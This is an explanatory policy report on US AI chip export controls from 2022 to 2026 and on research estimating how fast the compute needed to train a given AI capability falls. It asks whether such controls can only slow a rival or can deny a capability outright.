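# Can chip controls keep dangerous AI capabilities out of reach as the cost of reaching them falls?

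## What is the difference between slowing a rival and denying it a capability?

Chip controls are export rules that limit who may buy or use the specialised processors that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States has imposed them since October 2022, mainly on China. Some officials and analysts want the controls to keep Chinese models behind American ones. Others want to keep particular abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, away from people who would misuse them. The second aim is much harder to meet, because the computing needed to reach any fixed level of AI performance falls every year for everyone.

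Compute is the computing work used to train and run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. During training, chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until its output fits the training data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and it continues for as long as anybody uses the model. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so a group without enough compute to train a model may still be able to run one that somebody else trained.

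The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date. Many developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, where they can refuse a request or close an account. Others publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the open-weight model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Whether a model is dangerous depends on its uplift, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools that person already has. A model that provides only information a search engine would find gives no uplift, however well it scores on tests.

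Governments control chips because chips are the input whose supply they can restrict. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out that China has plenty of data, engineers and factories, and that compute is one of the few remaining ingredients that are both scarce and controllable through their supply chains. By the forum's figures, chips from American firms supplied 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the United States, Europe and Japan produced 89 percent of the value in chipmaking equipment.

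### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

On October 7, 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. A year later it revised the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, officials had underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips when they wrote the first version. They had also relied too heavily on a limit to interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after sale. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, well past the 14- to 16-nanometre level at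 which the rules were supposed to hold Chinese chipmaking.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again extended and refined the rules on advanced chips and chipmaking in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide and added a control on the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in January 2026 it loosened the older rules for one class of chip. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer presume that they will refuse a licence to sell Nvidia's H200, or chips of similar or lower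 speed, to buyers in China. They decide case by case, provided that an American laboratory has tested the shipment and that sales of the product to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of the volume sold for use in the United States.

A much tighter rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers remote access, in which Chinese developers rented American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia,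 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, and it formally removes most of the 2025 framework. Enforcement has so far fallen well short. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Further bills on chip tracking, remote access and chipmaking equipment are before Congress. As of December 2026, the fastest chips remain off limits to China, the H200 class is available by licence, and it is unclear how well the new remote-access rule will work.

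### Two aims and two yardsticks

BIS stated the aim of staying ahead of a rival most clearly in January 2026, when it justified its new H200 policy by the need to maintain American technological superiority. It wrote the conditions so that the buyer's country would not exceed the United States in computing capabilities. The policy limits China's purchases of a chip to a fixed share of American purchases, so if American purchases double, the amount China may buy doubles too. Such a rule can preserve a lead for as long as officials enforce it, but it sets no limit on what Chinese developers can eventually train.

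Much of the policy debate also uses ratios. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security described the 2023 update as an effort to slow China's growth in chips, supercomputing and AI (CNAS 2023). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated in December 2026 how different policies would change the gap between the compute installed in the United States and the compute available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement, with the H200 licences withdrawn, would double the gap in 2027 from six times to twelve. By 2030 the gap would be seventeen times or five, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows. A more permissive, deal-making approach would leave it at five or three. But a twelvefold gap does not show whether one twelfth of American compute is enough to train a model that can run a damaging cyberattack.

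Statements of the absolute aim, denying a capability outright, are also easy to find. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the 2025 framework as a way to keep advanced AI out of the hands of malicious actors. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives as the first rationale for the 2022 rules the aim to "choke off" China's access to the future of AI. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links the November 2026 rule to growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design. The official purpose Johnson quotes, to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, would fit either aim. Such vagueness is fairly typical, and it lets supporters use evidence that a control slows a rival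 to claim that it denies the rival a capability.

Official texts tend to blur the difference between slowing a rival and denying it a capability. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, argues that whether better algorithms undermine chip controls depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter. If the goal includes preventing China from reaching certain capabilities at all, algorithmic progress could undermine the policy.

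The two aims need different measures. Whether a control slows a rival depends on the gap between the rival's best model and the leader's best model on the same day. The control can work even while both models improve fast, as long as that gap holds. Denial depends on whether a particular actor has a particular capability by a given date, regardless of how good the leader's model is.

Some arguments for chip controls depend only on slowing a rival for a while. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic, a leading American developer, and many advocates of strict controls hold that the United States has a limited window, perhaps months, in which its advantage in compute matters most. If fully automated AI research gives the front-runner a decisive lead, a modest delay at the right moment could settle the contest,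 even if the rival later reached the same level. They add that the United States can afford to slow its own development for safety only if China slows down as well. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and others reply that automated research is an ordinary step in AI development, and that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. Both sides are arguing about who is ahead and for how long, and neither's case depends on China never acquiring a particular ability.

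The two aims overlap in practice. A control that slows a developer also delays its reaching any given level of capability, so it denies that capability for a time. The American Action Forum finds the same pattern in the Cold War, when the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a body known as CoCom. Those controls delayed the other side's technology but didn't prevent it from acquiring that technology. Denial is therefore best judged by how long it lasts, which depends on how the cost of the capability changes in the meantime.

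### Access and performance as costs fall

The standard account of how falling costs spread AI capabilities comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Their model has two steps. A developer invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware price performance, written f_h, turns the money into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into a level of performance p, assuming that the developer has enough training data:

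p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something measurable, such as a model's accuracy on a test set. Both functions improve with time. Better chips give more operations per dollar, and better methods give more performance per operation, so the same i yields a higher p each year.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier, a program that names the object in a photograph. Training one to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Most of the fall came from f_a. They report that hardware price performance doubled about every two years, a factor of four over the period, while the compute needed for this task halved every nine months, a factor of about forty. Together these give a factor of about 160, reasonably close to the 200-fold drop in price. Language models have also become cheaper to train.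 OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues derive two effects from the equation. The access effect is that the investment i needed to reach a given performance p falls over time, which makes that performance affordable to more actors. The performance effect is that a given investment i buys higher performance over time, which benefits everyone who trains models, including those already in front.

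Suppose an export control makes each operation cost a Chinese developer k times what it costs an American one, through smuggling premiums and slower substitute chips. In the same equation, the Chinese developer's performance is then f_a(f_h(i)/k). The relative aim is to keep this below the American developer's f_a(f_h(i)). With equal budgets, any k above 1 achieves that every year. The absolute aim is to keep it below some fixed level p*. If f_a and f_h keep rising at anything like their past pace, no constant k can do that permanently. For example, a control that multiplied the price of training the classifier by 100 would have left its target paying $500 in 2021, half of what an unrestricted buyer paid in 2017.

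The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a current example of the performance effect. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, that equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips with that combined speed, running at 40 percent of their peak for three months, would carry out about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is several times what GPT-3 took and about a quarter of 10^25, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed, in 2023. A data centre that offers its Chinese customers 12 million units in total stays outside the new control. Unless officials change the threshold, it will be the same in 2028, but by then better methods will let developers train higher-performing models beneath it.

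Pilz and colleagues use a hypothetical "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a certain level, to show how the two effects combine. They consider three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, have substantial budgets but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, small collaborations and academic groups. Heim and Pilz's summary of the paper, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, adds a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor has already reached by the time the secondary actor has X.

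| Date | Large compute investor | Secondary actor | Individual or small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | Below X | Below X | Below X |
| t = 1 | Reaches X | Below X | Below X |
| t = 2 | Has X and Y | Reaches X | Below X |
| t = 3 | Further ahead | Well past X | Reaches X |

In relative terms, nobody overtakes the large investor, and at t = 3 its model is still substantially better than anyone else's. But the secondary actor can reach X at t = 2, and everyone can by t = 3, so denial in the absolute sense has ended. The same improvement in efficiency produced both results. Heim and Pilz call the interval before many lower-resource groups can reproduce a new capability the "critical period", and they acknowledge that governments may sometimes want to gain time by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

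How much a chip rule can do depends on which column the worrying actor belongs in. China's leading developers fall somewhere between the first and second columns, and a chip rule can constrain them because they need thousands of chips. A criminal group or a lone extremist belongs in the third column and would not have ordered a cluster anyway. An export rule that names countries affects such people only indirectly, by making it harder for a well-equipped laboratory to train a model that it then publishes.

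Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate a concept and make no claim about the slopes, so the model shows the direction of change, but its speed has to be measured.

### What happens when the assumptions give way

The Capability X scenario assumes that each actor's budget stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from better chips and methods, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues drop these simplifications in turn. Dropping the first two favours the leaders, but dropping the third can eliminate the wait, because actors can then use a model that someone else trained.

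Budgets have not stayed constant. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the growth at the leading companies. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. Spending on this scale widens the gap between the leaders and everyone else, which helps anyone whose aim is to stay ahead. It does nothing to keep Capability X from a particular laggard, whose access depends on its own budget and the cost of reaching X. It may even bring that access forward, because a richer leader reaches X earlier and the cost of reaching it then starts to fall sooner. If the laggard's budget also grows, it will reach X sooner still.

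Secrecy does more to deny rivals a capability. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders keep their methods secret, the others have to work with an older and worse f_a, so the cost of X falls more slowly for them. Some large firms also design their own chips, which gives them a better f_h. Methods still spread through leaks, employees who change jobs and people who discover the same technique independently. Hampton's example is 01.AI, a Chinese start-up whose founder said it had trained its Yi-Lightning model for $3 million, against an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. In December 2024 users on a public ranking rated it level with several leading American models. Hampton warned against relying on one ranking, and a founder's figure for training cost may also be unreliable. Even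 so, a laboratory with a couple of thousand chips had come close to models whose makers used tens of thousands.

The simple model, however, leaves out the compute that researchers need to test new methods. A shortage of chips may therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as training runs. Hampton cites a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those in OpenAI's video generator Sora but could apply them only to clips a few seconds long because it lacked computing power. If the effect on algorithms is large, a chip control lowers both f_h and f_a for its target and buys more time than a count of chips would suggest. The extra delay would be smaller for a laboratory that copies methods others have already found.

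The third assumption, that people can use only what they train, fails most dramatically. A developer who sells access over the internet can monitor customers and cut them off, but one who publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, gives away all of the model's capabilities and cannot take them back. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets the same thing. In the table, everyone who has the weights and enough hardware to run the model then moves straight to the leader's position for that capability, whatever it would have cost them to train. Chip controls can still limit how many copies they run, but can no longer deny them the capability.

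Some dangerous capabilities may never require a large training run. Pilz and colleagues expect most to appear first in expensive general-purpose models, but they make an exception for specialised biological tools. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A similar tool that predicted how viral proteins interact with a host could help a weapons programme, and no plausible chip rule would stop anyone from doing that much computation.

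The threshold for a dangerous capability is also hard to locate before somebody crosses it. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, but real-world abilities sometimes appear rather suddenly, as three-digit addition did in language models. Developers may not notice a dangerous ability in their own model until the public has been using the model for a while, and by then part of the critical period has passed.

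### Ceilings, and why a lead does not cancel a hazard

In some tasks, the leaders have little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains have mattered little since. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. It can be technical, when a model has extracted everything its data contain about the task, or practical, when higher scores stop making any difference. For example, a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise twenty commands gains nothing from understanding rare words. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades because better chips and methods can improve the leaders' results only slightly. The access effect continues, so others catch up.

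For a business, this means a shrinking advantage, which it may defend by other means, such as building the model into products that customers already use. The consequence is worse for dangerous capabilities, because many harmful tasks require only a certain level of help. Suppose a model can guide a moderately skilled person through making a toxic agent. The leader may later have a model that gives the same guidance faster and with fewer mistakes, but the person with the older model can still make the agent, however far the frontier advances.

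A lead matters when the outcome depends on beating an opponent. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and litigation, in which the side with a slightly better model can take most of the reward. Computer security is partly like this, because a defender with a stronger model can find flaws before an attacker does, but the lead only helps if someone repairs them in time. Biology looks less favourable to defenders. In Pilz and colleagues' example, even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. A health ministry therefore cannot infer much about its exposure to such agents from the size of the American lead, whether three times or seventeen.

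A single threshold p* is a simplification. Harm comes in degrees, and a better model may let less skilled people succeed or let skilled people do more damage. It is more realistic to assume a series of thresholds, each of which the leader crosses first and others cross later. In that case, a chip control always denies its target the capabilities nearest the frontier, which still require more compute than the target can obtain. It protects least against capabilities that the frontier passed some years ago. How much it protects against a particular dangerous capability therefore depends on how far below the frontier that capability lies. Policymakers who aim only to preserve a lead don't need to know that distance.

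## How fast does the computing needed to train a given capability fall?

Researchers measure this fall by choosing a score on a test and listing the models that have reached it, with each model's release date and the number of operations used to train it. They keep only the models that needed less compute than any before them and fit a line to compute over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives g, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If the least compute used to reach that score was 10^25 operations one year and 10^24 the next, g is 10, and the compute needed halves every 12 × log 2 / log 10 = 3.6 months.

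In the equation from Pilz and colleagues, this isolates f_a, the step from operations to performance. Chips are also getting cheaper, so the price of a training run falls faster than g alone would suggest. Most of the difficulty in measuring this comes from the inputs. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. The best models also get nearly everything right on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, within a year or two, which ends the data series.

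### Images first, then text

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trace these measurements back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), who studied how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which is 1.7-fold a year, or a halving about every fifteen months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, estimated a halving time of nine months for image classifiers, or 2.5-fold a year.

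*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved every eight months, based on hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.83-fold reduction each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. This estimate is the usual source for the claim that training requirements fall threefold a year. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. It leaves out post-training, which became much more important after 2023 and in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

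Even for pretraining, the estimate is less certain than reporting it to two decimal places suggests. Later models used both newer methods and much more compute, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten, which would leave the annual rate only a little above twofold.

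### Putting many tests on one scale

The newer estimates try to include everything that makes a model useful, post-training among it. For that they need a measure that does not run out when a benchmark does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and fitted

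score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can compare two models that never took the same one. On the resulting scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models available have improved by about 0.55 a year.

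To find out how much of that came from better methods, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F_m:

C_m = k log F_m + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods rather than for a benchmark, and k for how much capability a developer gains by adding compute without changing the methods. The paper estimates k from three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. The paper then uses this value to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Better methods alone account for a little over half of the 0.55.

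The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The original Llama family gives 5-fold a year, Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the combined uncertainty runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, meaning those that need the least training compute for a given capability, whether or not they were the most capable. For these models, the central estimate rises to 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

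### Frontier efficiency and catch-up progress

Two different quantities go by the name of algorithmic progress, and only one of them tells us much about denial.

Frontier efficiency measures how far improved methods help the leading developers advance. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented figures to show how a company would probably calculate it. Suppose the company's 2025 model took 10^25 operations to train and its better 2026 model took 3 × 10^25. The company extrapolates from how performance improves with scale under the 2025 methods, and estimates that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or roughly threefold. Nobody does the larger run with the old methods, so the accuracy of the result depends on the extrapolation.

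Catch-up progress measures how much less compute a developer needs to match a capability that another developer has already reached with a known amount of compute. The later developer knows the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also use the leader's model to write training data, or train directly on that model's outputs, which is called distillation. Frontier efficiency gains can still be larger than catch-up gains if older methods would have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach a new level of capability.

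When chip controls are meant to deny an actor a capability, that actor is nearly always trying to reach something the leaders already have, so its prospects depend on catch-up progress. Frontier efficiency affects when the capability first appears and how far ahead the leaders are at that point, so it matters more for keeping a lead.

Which models to include depends on the question. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because they wanted to know what a training run's own compute achieves. Those models should be included when the question is whether controls can deny a capability, since a developer that is behind will use any help it can get. Leading companies therefore have some control over the catch-up rate, because they can slow it by closing accounts they suspect of distillation.

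### Sixteenfold or sixtyfold?

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured catch-up progress directly, using compute figures from the research group Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the decline in their compute between March 2023 and September 2025.

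For the median threshold, the computing needed for training fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to thresholds with better data came to 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba provide a check on these figures. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests, though its training took about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a tenth as many. That is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning to reach its answers and costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

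A critic objected that the result was largely due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods. Measuring from a wasteful model overstates the field's progress, because the next developer can match it with far less compute simply by being less wasteful. The critic suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

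Scher reran the numbers without either model. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but thought that such a large drop after removing two data points was itself a warning sign, and noted that the estimates varied widely between thresholds. At an index score of 45, the fitted decline is about 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with perhaps a tenth of the compute, a difference too large to come from one week's improvement in methods.

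The critic is right about the spread, and the longer series are a better guide. The thresholds at 5, 15 and 20 each have at least six record-setting models and more than two years of data. The computing needed to reach them fell 16-, 11- and 9-fold a year, respectively. An appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper also uses the direct method and finds falls ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

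Several biases push these figures up. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Picking the lowest compute at each date also favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Missing data on closed models probably biases the figures down. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold. The critic, despite having disputed the method, expected a fall of about 13-fold.

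### Why gains depend on scale

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this and found that, for the most important improvements, the reduction depends on the model's size.

They define the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C). If the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, f is constant. To test whether it is, they trained small language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and removed modern components one at a time. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over an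 older design, but they measured only a 7.9-fold improvement when they tested all the changes together.

The older design, the LSTM, processes text one piece after another. It was standard until the Transformer began replacing it in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models are Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to predict text modestly well and 29 times less to predict it better. By extrapolation, the advantage was 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute budget they use for 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed 352-fold.

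Only one other change in the study depended much on scale. In 2022 researchers corrected a widely used rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. This correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, hardly matters for small models but reduced the compute needed about 3.7-fold at 2023 compute budgets. Measured in logarithms, the two changes make up 88 percent of the total gain, which was 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The older estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times larger, and better data and many smaller improvements might account for the difference.

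For a training run of 10^16 operations, the same decade of progress may have cut the computing needed by a factor of only 20. Chips improved by more than that over ten years.

Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have been the growing benefit of one invention, the Transformer, as developers' budgets grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical in which everyone switched to Transformers in 2018, then kept building larger models without improving their methods. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at today's scale than at the scale of 2018, the standard calculation would show tenfold algorithmic progress since the switch, even though methods had not changed. The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever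 larger Transformers of one modern type improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

Their result is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023, so a slight error in the LSTM's slope would change the figure of 352 a great deal. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made answers much more expensive.

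### What an actor with little compute gets

Companies, government laboratories and even well-funded small groups can benefit substantially from algorithmic progress, because the slow progress seen at 10^16 operations applies to training runs the size of classroom exercises. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs that many operations in about 25 seconds at 40 percent of its peak speed. One server with eight H100s performs about 8 × 10^21 in a month, which is close to the budget at which Gundlach and colleagues find gains in the thousands.

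Evidence from somewhat larger runs is also less discouraging for the small actor. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. At the top of that range, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Most of the gain came from text that anybody can download, which chip controls would not restrict.

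Byrnes estimates a similar pace from the falling cost of matching OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Nanochat, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes roughly breaks this down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Only the improvements in methods and data reduce the number of operations needed, together by 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

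Small models have become about twice as compute-efficient each year, while catch-up estimates for much larger models centre on a tenfold gain or more. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because neither small-scale study includes the reasoning training that improved the larger models. Still, the gains from better methods depend on scale, which is a reason to expect a real difference, so chip controls may lose their effect unevenly. The compute needed for a new capability should fall quickly at first, for example from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, and more slowly as it approaches amounts at which the best methods lose their advantage, though nobody has measured how much more slowly.

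A developer under chip controls can still have enough compute to benefit from new methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations for its V3.2-Exp model of September 2025, far above the range in which new methods bring little. In Davidson's example, if the company runs its 2026 methods on its 2025 compute budget, which is a third of the size, the gain is 2.5-fold instead of about 3-fold. Those figures are also invented, but a modest shortage of compute does reduce the benefit from better methods only slightly. It may hinder the discovery of new methods more, because a method that works very well only at large scale looks unremarkable in a small experiment.

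Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek's V4 Pro at predicting unseen code and research papers, with about one-fiftieth of the pretraining compute. Magic, which has relatively few chips, spent around $500,000 and used half as many operations as GPT-3 took. A data centre just below the licensing threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule could do that much work in about six days. The comparison covers pretraining only, and other developers can't use the recipe unless Magic shares it or somebody rediscovers it. But the result shows that a developer can match the pretraining of the best open-weight models with far less compute, on a budget that chip controls can hardly reach.

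### The record in late 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released data that raised the question of whether progress had sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared yardstick for safety standards. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The post gave the loss for 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

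Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This isn't a sevenfold increase in g, because a company can lower its loss by spending more as well as by improving its methods, and the published series omits the compute behind each model. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user gw, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models in quick succession. If so, part of the jump is a one-time gain from that accumulated research, and the steep trend will not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't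 Worry About the Vase, notes that there may also be a measurement problem, since OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces and the test sample is small, but the blog's author doubts that this explains the whole pattern.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises on problems and developers reward good answers. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broad capability indices, including the regularly updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale, stayed on theirs,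 as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better ones.

For a fixed capability, the indices matter more than the loss, and neither they nor the public records of efficiency give any sign that g has jumped. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected seven long series of improvements in algorithms, two of them for training small neural networks. AI helped set some of the recent records in those two, but none of the seven series had clearly steepened by August. The companies' unpublished methods may be improving faster.

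Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He warned that a limit based on loss would ignore reinforcement learning, and wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. GPT-4 had already passed 10^25 in 2023, so these models are better at almost everything with less than ten times its training compute.

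A run of 10^26 operations would be hard to prevent with chip controls, because it needs only about 32,000 H100s for three months at 40 percent of peak speed. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, those chips would draw 45 megawatts, or 3 percent of the power that SemiAnalysis attributes to restricted Nvidia chips already in China. A rival mainly lacks Anthropic's methods and the compute to develop them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so chip controls may do more by limiting experiments than by preventing any single training run.

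Kaplan also noted that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If recent leading models used less compute than outsiders believed, frontier efficiency has improved faster than published estimates indicate. But if the first model to reach a capability used less compute than estimated, the compute needed for that capability has since fallen by less than it appeared, and catch-up progress has been slower.

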